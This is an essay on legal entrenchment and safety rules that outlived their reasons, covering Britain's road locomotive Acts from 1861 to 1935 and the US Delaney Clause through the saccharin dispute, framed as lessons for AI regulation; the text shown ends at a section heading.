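# Safety standards that outlived their rationale, from the Delaney Clause to nuclear licensing, and their lessons for AI safety rules

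## How a safety rule can outlast its reasons

A safety rule rests on beliefs about how something causes harm, how often, and what would prevent it. Those beliefs can change while the rule stays the same. In October 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of six synthetic flavourings that it judged safe in the amounts people eat. The FDA's *Food Additive Regulations; Synthetic Flavoring Agents and Adjuvants* (2018) gives only one reason for the decision, which is that all six had caused cancer in laboratory animals at much higher doses. The Delaney Clause, a 1958 provision, bars the agency from approving any additive found to cause cancer in animals, however small the risk to people.

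Rules with similar histories have governed early motor traffic, nuclear power, long-distance and supersonic flight, and genetically modified crops. In some of these cases nearly everyone accepts that the original reason no longer applies, but in others this is still disputed. Governments and companies writing safety requirements for artificial intelligence, a fast-changing technology, now have to decide how easy those requirements should be to change later.

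### What makes a rule entrenched

An entrenched rule is harder to change than to keep, because of its legal form, the way courts read it, or the number of people who would have to agree. Age alone does not make a rule entrenched. In *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, the legal scholars Levinson and Sachs (2015) point to laws against homicide, which endure because most people still want them. They hold that entrenchment requires some special obstacle between what a present majority wants and what the law provides. One sign of such an obstacle is that changing the rule is harder than it would be through a more direct channel, such as a simple majority vote. Another is that changing the rule is harder than creating it was. The two signs usually appear together, but the US Constitution clearly shows only the first, since amending it takes supermajorities but so did adopting it.

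Political support can protect a rule that is legally easy to repeal. Congress could repeal Social Security, the US public pension, by an ordinary vote, but the programme has created a large group of beneficiaries who defend it. Levinson and Sachs call this functional entrenchment, to distinguish it from formal entrenchment, which works through voting rules and procedures. A safety rule can plausibly gain defenders in the same way, since a company that has already paid to meet an expensive standard may be content for its next competitor to pay too.

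Entrenchment is not a fault in itself. Constitutions entrench rights on purpose, to protect them from shortsighted decisions, though the standing objection is that this lets past generations bind the living to choices that no longer fit. Levinson and Sachs also admit that the category has unclear boundaries. One difficulty is that every law is by definition slightly entrenched, because changing it always takes some work and keeping it takes none. The degree of entrenchment is therefore what matters, and it depends a good deal on the law's form.

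### Five legal forms, from hardest to easiest to change

The usual order runs from treaty through statute, agency regulation and guidance to voluntary commitment.

A treaty ranks first because many governments have to accept a change. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver, which left the status of automated vehicles uncertain. The UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) sets out the remedy, a new article that treats the requirement as met, on certain conditions, when an automated system drives. The United Nations treaty record dates the notice of the amendment to January 2021 and its acceptance to January 2022, about a year later, not counting the negotiation of the text. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, is only a statute and has stood since 1958. The ranking therefore reflects how many parties must consent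 to a change, and only loosely predicts how long the change will take.

Changing a U.S. federal statute normally requires both houses of Congress to pass a bill and the president to sign it. As Levinson and Sachs observe, senators, representatives and presidents answer to different majorities, so "majority rule" probably understates the support a bill needs. Still, American law does not let a legislature declare a statute unrepealable. A later Congress always has the power to act, though it may lack the agreement or the interest to do so.

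Regulations are rules with the force of law that an agency issues under a statute. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the normal procedure. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the significant ones and then publishes a final rule. Repeal generally takes the same steps, and courts examine it as closely as they examine a new rule. To repeal a regulation it no longer supports, an agency must give good reasons for the change, address any earlier factual findings that contradict those reasons, and consider people who have relied on the old rule.

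It is now less clear how far that describes practice. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, document frequent use of exceptions to the procedure, above all one for "good cause" that courts have treated as an emergency measure. They cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31% of final rules between 20 January and 31 July 2025. Many such rules take effect before a judge has reviewed them, but courts can still strike them down later. In 2026 a federal district court struck down much of an immigration-appeals rule that the Justice Department had issued this way, and the government has appealed. Revesz (2025), in *New Challenges for Federal Regulations*, finds that regulations have faced steadily higher hurdles in court over the last decade. An agency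 that wants to update a regulation rather than just delete it has to write a new one that can clear those hurdles.

Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or plans to use its powers. It does not bind anyone the way a regulation does, and the agency can generally issue or withdraw it without asking for comments. A voluntary commitment is even easier to change, because the company that made it can revise it without anyone's permission, though customers, employees or investors may object.

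### How a court's reading hardens a rule

A court can make any of these forms harder to change without altering a word of the text. This is clearest with statutes. An agency may read a phrase flexibly for years, but once a court holds that the phrase has one meaning, only the legislature can restore that flexibility. This happened to the Delaney Clause in 1987 and 1992, when federal appeals courts refused to let agencies overlook trivial cancer risks. When the petition against the flavourings was open for comment in 2016, some commenters urged the FDA to read the clause more loosely. The FDA replied in its 2018 decision that the courts had already rejected that reading.

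Courts can also make other kinds of rules harder to change. If a court settles what a treaty means, governments that dislike the interpretation have to amend the treaty. Bowers and Sheffner report that courts generally treat suspending a published regulation as amending it, so even a pause requires the full procedure. If a document labelled as guidance imposes binding duties, a court can classify it as a regulation, which makes it subject to the procedure for regulations. A company's promise may become an obligation if a court finds that it was part of a contract.

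A court's interpretation of a statute is itself hard to overturn. In *Kimble v. Marvel Entertainment* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court considered abandoning its own half-century-old rule that a patent holder may not collect royalties for use of an invention after the patent expires. Six justices kept the rule. *Property and Contract at a Legal Acme?* (Golden, 2015) notes that they did so while conceding a "broad scholarly consensus" against its economics. They reasoned that overruling a precedent takes more than a belief that it was wrong, and that the bar is higher when the precedent interprets a statute, because Congress can correct the error. *take it across the street* (Blackman, 2015) reproduces the passage in which the court said critics "can take their objections across the street", meaning to Congress. The court also counted it in the rule's favour that Congress had passed up several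 chances to reverse it.

Justice Alito, in dissent, had little hope that Congress would help. "Passing legislation," he wrote, in a line the New York Times quoted, "is no easy task." He seems right on the practical point, whatever one thinks of the legal one. If the court waits for Congress, and treats Congress's silence as a reason to keep waiting, an interpretation of the law that hardly any specialist defends can survive even though either institution could end it.

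The U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* has probably strengthened the effect. For decades, under *Chevron* deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron Framework* explains. An agency could thus move from one reasonable reading to another as evidence came in. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. However, a court may still conclude that Congress gave the agency discretion, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* points out. An agency's ability to change its reading therefore depends largely on whether the drafters wrote that discretion into the statute.

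### Four kinds of rule

A rule's design, as well as its legal form, affects how well it ages. Four terms are useful here, and a single rule can fit more than one.

- A hazard-based rule applies whenever a thing is capable of causing harm at some dose, whatever the actual exposure. A school that bans peanuts from the building, without asking whether any pupil has an allergy, has adopted one.
- A risk-based rule weighs how likely and how large the harm is under actual conditions. A lifeguard who decides each morning, from the waves and currents, whether to close the beach is applying one.
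- A process-based rule depends on how someone made a thing and not on its properties. A shop that stocks only cheese from pasteurised milk will turn away a perfectly clean raw-milk cheese.
- A performance-based rule sets a result and leaves the means open. If a fire door must hold back a fire for thirty minutes, the builder may use steel, timber or anything else that does it.

American food law contains the first two side by side. For most additives, the FDA applies a risk-based test, asking whether competent scientists can be reasonably certain that the substance is harmless as people will use it. It must consider probable consumption and cumulative effects. The Delaney Clause, by contrast, ends the inquiry once an additive is found to cause cancer in an animal. The 2018 decision was also partly process-based, since it banned the synthetic version of a chemical found in grapes but left the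 chemically identical natural version legal.

A risk-based rule can take account of new evidence without amendment, because the evidence changes the result of applying the rule. A hazard-based rule cannot take account of new findings about exposure, but it is easier to apply and harder to argue around, and it does not require anyone to trust an official's estimate of how much people eat. Performance-based rules work well with new methods if someone can measure the result. Process-based rules can fail when someone invents a process that the rules' writers had not heard of.

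### How a rationale lapses

A safety rule can outlast its reasons when the science changes. In *Food Additive Reform*, Armstrong and Dunaif argue for repealing the Delaney Clause and recall the common understanding in 1958 that no amount of a carcinogen could be shown to be safe. The FDA now assumes that chemicals that cause tumours indirectly have a level of exposure below which the risk is negligible. For chemicals that react directly with DNA, the traditional assumption is still that no dose is free of risk, so the change in the science only partly undercut the 1958 belief.

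In other cases, the technology has improved while the scientific understanding of the harm has stayed the same. If engines fail less often, a rule that keeps twin-engine aircraft close to an airport prevents fewer accidents than it used to, even though an engine failure over the ocean is still as dangerous.

Measurement can also become more sensitive. Armstrong and Dunaif write that laboratories could routinely detect chemicals in parts per thousand when Congress passed the clause and can now detect them in parts per trillion, a billionfold difference. A rule whose limit is effectively zero then becomes stricter without anyone voting to change it, because better instruments detect traces in products that had always contained them.

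Finally, a rule may come to cover things that nobody considered when it was written. The drafters of 1968 presumably had human drivers in mind because there were no others. The original reason can still hold for the original cases, as it does for requiring a driver in an ordinary car. Some mismatch of this kind is hard to avoid because a technology is easiest to control while people know least about its effects, a problem that writers on technology call the Collingridge dilemma.

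### Two kinds of error

A safety rule can go wrong by forbidding something safe or by allowing something harmful. If the evidence stays the same, tightening the rule makes the first error more common and the second less common. Better evidence can reduce both, but only if the rule allows people to act on it.

A regulator's mistake is easier to notice when it allows a harmful product than when it forbids a safe one. The harmful product may lead to injured patients, lawsuits and an inquiry, and critics can name the official who approved it. Most people who would have benefited from the safe product never learn that they lost anything. An official who wants a quiet career therefore has more reason to fear approving a harmful product, which favours leaving an old prohibition in place.

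This asymmetry has limits. Companies that already sell a product notice at once when they lose it. The flavour industry's trade association objected publicly to the 2018 decision, even though the FDA (2018) gave manufacturers 24 months to reformulate. The missing complaints are about products that nobody went on to develop, because no trade association represents them. Some victims of lax rules are also hard to identify, since a person with cancer can rarely trace the tumour to one ingredient. The more visible error is not necessarily the more damaging one, because the damage depends on the case, and in particular on whether the harm could be undone.

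### Testing whether the reason has gone

The claim that a rule has outlived its rationale is factual. Readers can test it by asking what people believed when they adopted the rule, what researchers know now, and who disputes that the reason has gone, and on what grounds.

An old rule's critics tend to write its history, so it is easy to overlook the reasons people still have for supporting it. *FDA removes 7 carcinogenic flavorings from approved food additives list* quotes Laura MacCleery, policy director of one of the groups that had petitioned for the 2018 ban, welcoming it as "an important victory for consumer confidence". Armstrong and Dunaif quote a scientist from another petitioning group who admired the Delaney Clause for its simplicity: if tests show that something causes cancer, keep it out of food. That principle may be a poor way to regulate flavourings, but it does not depend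 on the toxicology of 1958. Someone who distrusts exposure estimates, or who sees no reason to accept even a tiny cancer risk for the sake of a flavour, can still hold it today knowing the current evidence.

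## Britain's road locomotive laws and the motor car, 1861 to 1935

Britain's "Red Flag Act" of 1865 is probably the most familiar example of a safety rule that outlived its reasons. Parliament removed the flag requirement from the national rules for England in 1878, several years before Karl Benz built his first car. The popular story is therefore wrong that every motor car had to follow a man with a red flag until 1896. The story also holds that Britain lost the car industry to France and Germany because of the law, but how much the remaining rules hurt British carmakers is harder to settle.

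| Act | Speed limit | Attendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1861 | 10 mph in the country, 5 mph in towns | At least two people in charge |
| 1865 | 4 mph in the country, 2 mph in towns | Three, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag |
| 1878 (England) | Unchanged | Three, one of them walking at least 20 yards ahead, with no flag |
| 1896 | 14 mph for vehicles under three tons, 12 mph in practice | No walker for vehicles under three tons |
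| 1903 | 20 mph for the same light vehicles | No walker, but registration and driving licences |

### What the 1865 Act was for

In the 1860s nearly all the self-propelled vehicles on British roads were heavy steam traction engines, which farmers and contractors used for ploughing, threshing and hauling. The 1861 Act let them travel at up to 10 mph, but it also allowed the Home Secretary to restrict them wherever local authorities reported danger. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Home Secretary Sir George Grey told the House of Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned the engines from a district, but that in several places he had allowed them only at night. The permitted hours generally ran from 10 or 11 pm to 6 or 7 am.

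Farmers could hardly work if their engines could travel only at night. Lord Kinnaird, who owned two engines and had farms five miles apart, told the House of Lords that he would have to give up the engines if the restriction applied to him. In the same debate, Hansard reports, the Earl of Hardwicke complained that appeals to the Home Secretary had almost ended a valuable means of haulage. The 1865 bill, which Hansard describes as a measure "for agricultural and other purposes", proposed to remove the Home Secretary's power to impose such restrictions. In exchange, engines would go more slowly and a third attendant would walk ahead. The Earl of Carnarvon thought this too lenient and called the loss of the Home Secretary's power dangerous. The Red Flag Act was therefore partly a relaxation for owners whose engines could travel only at night.

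The hazards were real, although MPs disagreed about their size. Grey said that there had been fatal accidents. Another member pointed out that a nine-foot-wide engine might meet a carriage in a twelve-foot lane, and a third worried that small ratepayers would have to pay for road damage. Much of the argument was about horses. One MP said that engines had passed through the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness, who had driven one 160 miles from Inverness to John o'Groats, claimed that he had frightened many people but no horses.

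The figure of sixty yards seems to have had little basis. One MP wanted a hundred, while another wanted the man immediately in front of the engine. The Commons voted 90 to 32 to make sixty yards the maximum distance, but the final Act made it the minimum. The flag was apparently a late addition, since Carnarvon described a man signalling with his hand when he discussed the bill after the Commons had passed it.

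*The growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of the Buchanan Report, a British government study of traffic in towns, says instead that Parliament originally passed the Acts to protect the railways from steam coaches. Railway and coaching interests may well have damaged the steam coaches of the 1830s, which faced very high road tolls. But those coaches had almost disappeared by the 1860s, and the MPs who promoted the 1865 bill were trying to help farmers. The parliamentary debates give the railway explanation little support, though it could still be partly true, since private lobbying may not show up in debates.

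After 1865 the fear about horses became less justified, though it still had some basis for heavy engines. In an 1877 debate recorded in Hansard, an MP recalled that a parliamentary committee of 1873 had found that even witnesses hostile to the engines admitted that horses soon got used to them. Parliament then dropped the flag and cut the walker's distance to twenty yards, while allowing counties to make bylaws. But Hansard for July 1883 records an MP's question about an accident in Derbyshire, where a traction engine had frightened the horses pulling an excursion party, and the MP said that such accidents were frequent.

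### How the law caught the motor car

The Acts applied to any locomotive "propelled by steam or other mechanical power", with no minimum weight. According to *Thomas Parkyns* on Grace's Guide, the steam tricycle that Sir Thomas Parkyns exhibited in 1881 weighed 220 lb. The 1865 Act allowed locomotives of up to 14 tons, more than a hundred times as much. According to Motorcycle Timeline, an enthusiasts' site, a court fined him a shilling for riding the tricycle improperly. He appealed, arguing that such light machines had not existed when Parliament passed the law, but lost. After that, only Parliament could loosen the rule, just as only Congress could loosen the Delaney Clause a century later.

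Early motorists made the same argument, with the same result. Knight (1909), in *John Henry Knight*, recalled defending the small petrol car he had built before a court in Farnham, Surrey, in 1895. He argued that the laws could not cover a car weighing under five hundredweight (560 lb) because lawmakers had never thought of such a thing, and that every country in Europe except Russia and Turkey allowed such cars. The court fined him half a crown on each of two summonses. He went on testing the car on a private farm road about 700 yards long, and once saw a policeman hiding behind a bush there.

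In January 1896 a constable in Kent chased down Walter Arnold, a Benz dealer, who had driven past his cottage at about 8 mph, where the limit was 2 mph. Arnold's lawyer argued that the Local Government Board, the department responsible for the law, had admitted that Parliament never meant it to cover horseless carriages. *the not quite so fast and the furious* (2025), an article from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, quotes a newspaper report of the reply, that it was "not for the Magistrates to inquire into future legislation". The lawyer was right about the department's view, but that view could not change the law's definition. Hansard shows that in June 1895 the department's minister had told the Commons that the law was aimed mainly at engines used for traction and in practice prohibited cars.

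Enforcement varied. Evelyn Ellis drove his French Panhard from Southampton to Datchet in July 1895 and is said to have tried unsuccessfully over the following months to provoke a prosecution.

Some of the confusion about the red flag dates from these years. Knight remembered one of his summonses as being for not having a flag, but The Independent's *Happy birthday to the oldest offence in the book* (1995) gives the charges as having no licence and driving during prohibited hours. Grace's Guide's *John Adolphus Koosen (c1860-1913)* reports that a motorist paid a shilling in December 1895 for driving without a man carrying a flag. This may reflect a local bylaw, since some counties tried to keep the flag after 1878, or may be a loose description of the offence. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out that the constable in Arnold's case asked for a person walking in front and did not mention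 a flag. Henry Chaplin, the minister in charge of the 1896 bill in the Commons, was less careful. Hansard records him telling MPs that existing law required a man 20 yards ahead "waving a red flag in his hand".

From 1878, the national rule in England required someone to walk ahead of the vehicle but not to carry a flag, and it applied to cars until November 1896. Even without the flag, the rule kept cars to walking pace.

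### The exemption of 1896

Once a government wanted to change the law, Parliament took only fourteen months to do it, with a general election in between. The minister's single-clause bill of June 1895 to exempt cars lapsed when the Liberal government fell that month. The new Conservative government introduced its own version in March 1896, and it became law in August. The 1865 rules had no special legal protection, and they had probably survived the tricycle case mainly because few people yet owned a vehicle that an exemption would have helped.

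According to Hansard, Lord Harris, who introduced the bill in the Lords, admitted that the department had written it "in the dark" because nobody in Britain had experience of these vehicles. The maximum weight for exempt vehicles started at two tons, rose to four in the Lords and ended at three. Some MPs feared that heavier vehicles would ruin country roads at the ratepayers' expense. Henry Hobhouse wanted Parliament to fix the speed limit itself, whereas A. J. Mundella wanted all such limits left to regulations, so that officials could adapt them as the invention developed.

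The Act was a compromise between them. The text in vLex's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* sets a ceiling of 14 mph and allows the Local Government Board to prescribe any lower speed. The Board chose 12 mph. It could lower the limit on its own authority, but raising it above 14 mph required a new Act. Parliament passed one in 1903 that raised the limit to 20 mph. The 1903 Act had a sunset clause, under which it would lapse at the end of 1906 unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing it, and the 20 mph limit lasted until the end of 1930.

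The 1896 Act exempted light vehicles from the old rules but kept them for heavy ones, though people often suppose it abolished them altogether. vLex's *Cooper v Hawkins* concerns a man charged with driving a steam locomotive through Aldershot at more than 2 mph in February 1903. He escaped liability because the engine belonged to the Crown, which the 1865 Act did not mention. In 1916 a barrister writing in Commercial Motor still listed the Acts of 1865 and 1878 among the main laws on heavy locomotives, and complained that it was difficult to work out which sections remained in force.

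### Did the law hold back British carmakers?

Introducing the government's bill in March 1896, Lord Harris said that the existing law prevented the use of light locomotives "and consequently the manufacture", according to Hansard. The dates fit this view. Benz patented his car in 1886 and was selling cars by the end of the decade, and the French firms Panhard & Levassor and Peugeot began selling theirs in about 1891. In Britain, the Daimler Motor Company was founded in Coventry in 1896 and delivered its first cars the next year. British production therefore began about six years after French production, and almost as soon as the law allowed ordinary driving.

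But there were very few cars in Britain before 1895. Science Museum Group's *Motor car* identifies Ellis's Panhard, which made its first British journey in July 1895, as the first car imported into the country. The Buchanan Report names a Benz of 1888 instead. On either date, the motorists subject to the law were a handful of enthusiasts. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the law did not hold back the car, since people are unlikely to import a car that they can only drive at walking pace.

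Other explanations for the late start are unrelated to the speed limit. Chaplin told the Commons that foreigners held the main patents. F. R. Simms had acquired the British rights to Daimler's engine, but they soon passed to H. J. Lawson, a company promoter who spent much of his investors' money on patents. Lawson floated his British Motor Syndicate in July 1895, while the old law was still in force, so at least one promoter could raise capital, even if little of it went into factories. Demand was also low. An opponent of the bill put the price of a car at £250, several years' pay for a labourer. Historians of the French industry also point to France's well-built main roads and its wealthy buyers in Paris.

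Another reason, Knight's memoir suggests, is that the machines barely worked. His driving belts slipped, his carburettor failed in cold weather and his wire wheels gave out. He had already abandoned one engine in the 1870s because it was too heavy for its power. A looser law would have let him find these faults sooner on public roads, but he would still have had to fix them.

The law probably cost British carmakers a few years and did little lasting damage. By 1914 Britain had nearly 400,000 motor vehicles, according to the Buchanan Report. By the usual estimates, British factories were then building fewer vehicles than French factories but more than those in Germany, where Benz and Daimler had started without any such law. The law may have done more harm to light steam vehicles. Motorcycle Timeline claims that orders for Parkyns's tricycle had "flowed in" before he lost his appeal, and that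 British vehicle development then stopped for fifteen years. That is one site's judgement, and nobody can know how many vehicles inventors would have built without the law.

### Abolition in 1930 and the 30 mph limit

By the late 1920s drivers were ignoring the 20 mph limit almost everywhere. The Road Traffic Act 1930 abolished it for cars and motorcycles but kept limits for heavier vehicles. The argument for abolition was that a law nearly everyone broke was bringing the law as a whole into contempt. Lord Buckmaster later told the House of Lords that nobody had expected abolition to make pedestrians safer. So Parliament dropped the limit because it had stopped working, even though the danger it addressed had grown since it was introduced.

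Parliament changed course four years later with the Road Traffic Act 1934, which imposed a 30 mph limit in built-up areas from March 1935.

Official statistics for Great Britain show 4,886 road deaths in 1926 and 7,305 in 1930, the last year of the 20 mph limit. Deaths fell to 6,691 in 1931 and 6,667 in 1932, then rose to 7,343 in 1934. In 1935 they fell by about 11%, to 6,502, even though there were more vehicles on the roads.

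These national totals cannot separate the effects of speed limits from those of other changes at the time. Deaths were lower in 1931 and 1932, after the speed limit was abolished, but the 1930 Act also made third-party insurance compulsory, the first Highway Code appeared in 1931, and an economic slump may have reduced traffic. Deaths fell again in 1935, but compulsory driving tests and many new pedestrian crossings arrived at about the same time as the 30 mph limit. That limit may well have helped, since a slower car gives people more time to react and hits them less hard. The totals are also weak evidence about the earlier 20 mph limit, because so few drivers had obeyed it.

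The new limit was 50 percent higher than the one Parliament had abolished, and it applied only where people lived close to the road. The Acts of 1861 and 1865 had also distinguished between town and country.

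## The Delaney Clause from 1958 to the 1987 court ruling

Parliament exempted the motor car within fourteen months of a government asking it to. The Delaney Clause has survived much stronger opposition. The FDA objected to the clause before Congress passed it and later found several ways around it. In 1987 a federal appeals court rejected the boldest of these.

### The text and how it became law

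The Delaney Clause is part of the Food Additives Amendment of 1958, which for the first time required the FDA to approve most new additives before they were sold. Under the U.S. Code, an additive cannot count as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals that eat it, or if it causes cancer in other tests that are "appropriate" for judging food additives. The clause makes no allowance for an additive's benefits.

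Congress put near-identical clauses in two other parts of the same law. One, from 1960, covers colours in food, drugs and cosmetics. The other covers drugs given to livestock, and accounts of its date differ. *Regulation of Cancer-Causing Food Additives* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives 1962. *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978), by Merrill, the FDA's chief counsel in 1976 and 1977, gives 1968, when Congress moved these drugs from the food additive rules to their own section.

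The food additive clause has never covered ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, such as salt and sugar, or those that the government had sanctioned before 1958, because the legal definition of "food additive" excludes them. Neither exemption applies to colours.

James Delaney, a congressman from New York, led an investigation into chemicals in food from 1950 to 1952. The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) traces what happened to his proposal. The FDA argued that it singled out cancer unnecessarily, since the agency's own bill would keep out any additive not shown to be safe. The House committee agreed at first and reported a bill without the clause on 28 July 1958. By the House debate on 13 August, Delaney had persuaded the committee to add it. The FDA's parent department had dropped its objection in return for narrower wording. The original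 wording would have counted any cancer in any test animal, however the animal received the substance. The committee moved so fast that its chairman's prepared speech still described the bill without the clause. Only one member openly opposed the clause, saying it would be impossible to administer.

Few people in Congress seem to have thought the clause added much. The Senate committee wrote that the bill meant the same with or without it, and that the FDA agreed. That was reasonable in 1958. If nobody could identify a safe dose of a carcinogen, the ordinary safety test would keep carcinogens out too. The clause would make a difference only if scientists later learned to tell a dangerous dose from a negligible one.

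### What scientists knew

According to an industry count that Judge Williams (1987) repeats in *Public Citizen v. Young*, scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958. By 1978 they knew of 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. About 1,000 substances were used as direct additives in 1958, many never tested for cancer. GAO reports that Congress expected to find a few harmful ones and remove them easily. Laboratories at the time also missed most of the traces that modern instruments detect.

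Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, gave the fullest defence of the ban in 1960, when Congress was considering the clause for colours. He said that "no one can tell us with any assurance at all" how to set a safe dose of a carcinogen. He argued that people were already exposed to some carcinogens they could not avoid, so it made sense not to add more. He also promised to ask Congress for more discretion once there was a sound scientific basis for it.

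Other experts disagreed with him. A panel of the president's science advisers reported in 1960 that carcinogens at some dietary levels had a close to zero probability of causing cancer in animals. Some scientific witnesses wanted to let the FDA permit minute amounts after expert review. The House committee considered these proposals and rejected them because it thought they would weaken the clause. Congress had therefore heard the main argument for flexibility, though it could not have foreseen the details of modern toxicology.

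*The 37 year history of the Delaney Clause* (1996), a critical review, identifies a deeper mistake, the 1950s belief that chemicals in the environment cause most human cancers. Smoking, alcohol and diet have turned out to matter much more. The review concludes that the clause has saved no lives. Nobody has measured the effects of additives that never reached the market, so this can't be known, but the review's findings make a large benefit unlikely.

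### From a rodent test to a human risk

A standard cancer test in the late 1970s used about 600 rats and mice. One group received none of the substance, a second received the "maximum tolerated dose", and a third received less. The maximum tolerated dose is roughly the most an animal can take without dying early of something other than cancer. Dosing began when the animals were six weeks old and continued for the rest of their lives. Pathologists then examined their tissues for tumours. GAO estimated that a test cost more than $500,000 and took up to three or four years.

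The doses have to be high because the groups are small. A study of 600 animals, split between two species, two sexes and three dose levels, has 50 animals in each group. Suppose an additive, in the amount people eat, gives cancer to one person in 10,000, or 24,000 people in a population of 240 million. If rats were equally sensitive, a group of 50 on the same dose would most likely show no extra tumours. Researchers therefore raise the dose until such an effect would be visible.

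Of the 19 industry scientists who discussed animal tests with GAO, 17 thought that very high doses could disturb an animal's metabolism and so cause cancers that would not occur at lower doses. Supporters of the tests pointed out that nobody had proved any of about 140 rodent carcinogens harmless to people. This is weak evidence, because studies of human populations can rarely rule out a small risk. Supporters also noted that all but two of about 30 known human carcinogens caused cancer in animals. That suggests the tests seldom miss a human carcinogen, but it does not show how often they implicate a chemical that is harmless to people.

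A positive test shows that a substance can cause cancer at some dose. Quantitative risk assessment tries to estimate how many people the substance would harm at the doses they receive. The assessor works out how the tumour rate in animals changes with dose, extends that relationship down to human exposures, and adjusts for differences between rodents and people.

The second step matters most, because the assessor has no measurements at low doses and has to assume a formula. Most federal agencies used the "one-hit" model, in which a single random change to a cell's DNA can start a tumour. In its simplest form, the added risk at dose *d* is 1 − e^(−*bd*), where *b* is a constant fitted to the animal results. At low doses this is almost exactly *bd*, so the added risk is proportional to the dose. If a dose gives cancer to an extra 10% of rats, a dose a million times smaller has an added risk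 of about one in ten million. A model with a threshold, below which a dose adds no risk, could be fitted to the same rat data and put the added risk at zero. Radiation protection relies on a similar straight-line relationship between dose and risk.

The choice of model can affect a risk estimate more than any other factor. The National Academy of Sciences compared estimates for saccharin, the artificial sweetener, based on one set of rat data. If every American drank one diet soft drink a day for life, the estimates ranged from 0.22 to 1,144,000 cases of bladder cancer, depending on the model. A risk estimate therefore means little unless the assessor states the model. One-hit models usually give the highest estimates, so a tiny risk from one of them is more reassuring than the same figure from a model that tends to give lower estimates.

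### The exception for animal drugs

Congress made the first exception in 1962, for farmers who used diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone and known carcinogen that made cattle grow faster. The exception allowed a carcinogen in animal feed if it did not harm the animals and if a government-approved test found no residue in their meat, milk or eggs.

The phrase "no residue" soon caused difficulty, because a more sensitive test might find a residue where an older one had found none. From 1973 the FDA tried to solve this by deciding what cancer risk was too small to matter, calculating the amount of residue that would produce that risk, and requiring a test that could detect that amount. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (Cooper 1985) describes how the agency revised this method several times and was still working on it in 1985. A later Justice Department opinion, *The Food and Drug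 Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection*, confirmed that the FDA did not have to adopt the best test available, so better instruments would not automatically tighten the rule. But the method required officials to name an acceptable risk of cancer, which Congress had not let them do for ordinary additives.

### Saccharin

On 9 March 1977 the FDA announced that it would have to ban saccharin from food because a Canadian study had confirmed that the sweetener caused cancer in rats. Saccharin was the only non-nutritive sweetener then approved in the United States. The agency estimated that drinking one can of diet drink a day raised a person's risk of bladder cancer by between zero and four in 10,000. Merrill records the public disbelief that followed, including a congressman's proposal for a label warning that Canadians had found saccharin "dangerous to your rat's health".

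Later that year Congress forbade the FDA to act against saccharin for eighteen months and ordered studies of the sweetener and of food safety law. It extended the moratorium repeatedly, and the FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991. Congress left the clause itself unchanged. By protecting the one product that millions of people wanted, it probably removed most of the pressure to change the general rule.

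The rats got cancer, apparently for a reason that does not apply to people. James Martin, a congressman who had taught chemistry, suggested in 1977 that such enormous doses might physically irritate the bladder. He pointed out that the tumours appeared only when both mother and offspring ate the highest dose, and not when saccharin made up 2% of the diet. Later research supported a similar explanation. In rats, large amounts of sodium saccharin helped form a solid deposit in the urine that damaged the bladder lining, and the cells that grew back sometimes became tumours. Human urine has a different composition, and the deposit does not appear to form in it. In 2000 the US National Toxicology Program took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens.

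This is strong evidence that a positive rodent test can mislead. It might not have prevented a saccharin ban under the clause, since the sweetener still caused cancer in an animal. But the FDA had sometimes accepted similar arguments. It allowed selenium, a nutrient, in animal feed on the theory that selenium caused tumours only by first damaging the liver, which happened only at high doses.

Saccharin was also an unusual case. Between the early 1950s and 1977, by Merrill's count, the FDA banned 14 food constituents because they caused cancer in animals, and it expressly relied on the clause for only three. The clause may have had more influence on products that never reached the agency. Industry scientists told GAO that a bad result in a quick laboratory test was usually enough to end work on a new substance, because the substance was likely to prove carcinogenic. Some companies would presumably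 have dropped such products even without the clause.

### The case for keeping the ban

After the saccharin dispute, GAO asked former FDA officials, medical researchers, consumer groups and companies what should happen to the clause. Forty respondents favoured changing it and ten favoured keeping it as it was. Half of the forty came from industry, so the total does not measure scientific opinion, but medical researchers also favoured change, by twelve to three.

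One of the researchers who disagreed said flexibility would be disastrous for the FDA, which would find itself "in the midst of every scientific, political, social, and economic battle". A company that wants to sell a carcinogen under a flexible rule can hire experts to argue for a lower risk estimate, and the saccharin models show how much room they would have. Under a flat ban, officials can point to the law. There was still a political fight over saccharin, but the ban moved it to Congress, where elected politicians had to take responsibility for the result.

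Consumer groups also worried about combined exposure. One representative argued that if a dinner contains five additives, each with a lifetime risk of one in a million, the diner faces a risk of five in a million. The arithmetic is right, but the total is small. Williams later cited an industry calculation that a person would need more than 2,000 such exposures to reach 1% of the cancer risk of smoking.

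Interactions are harder to dismiss, because two substances together can cause more cancer than the sum of their separate effects, and testing one chemical at a time on animals will not detect this. GAO noted that interactions can also reduce cancer. Nobody knew which effect was more common in an ordinary diet, and people cannot easily avoid additives, so a cautious person had some reason to prefer the ban.

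The critics could not agree on a replacement. Of those GAO interviewed, thirteen wanted the FDA to set an acceptable level of risk, thirteen wanted it to weigh risks against benefits, and four wanted it to compare the health risks of using an additive with those of doing without it. Opinion polls gave Congress no clear signal either, since people supported a general ban on cancer-causing additives but opposed banning saccharin.

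### Trace constituents and *Scott v. FDA*

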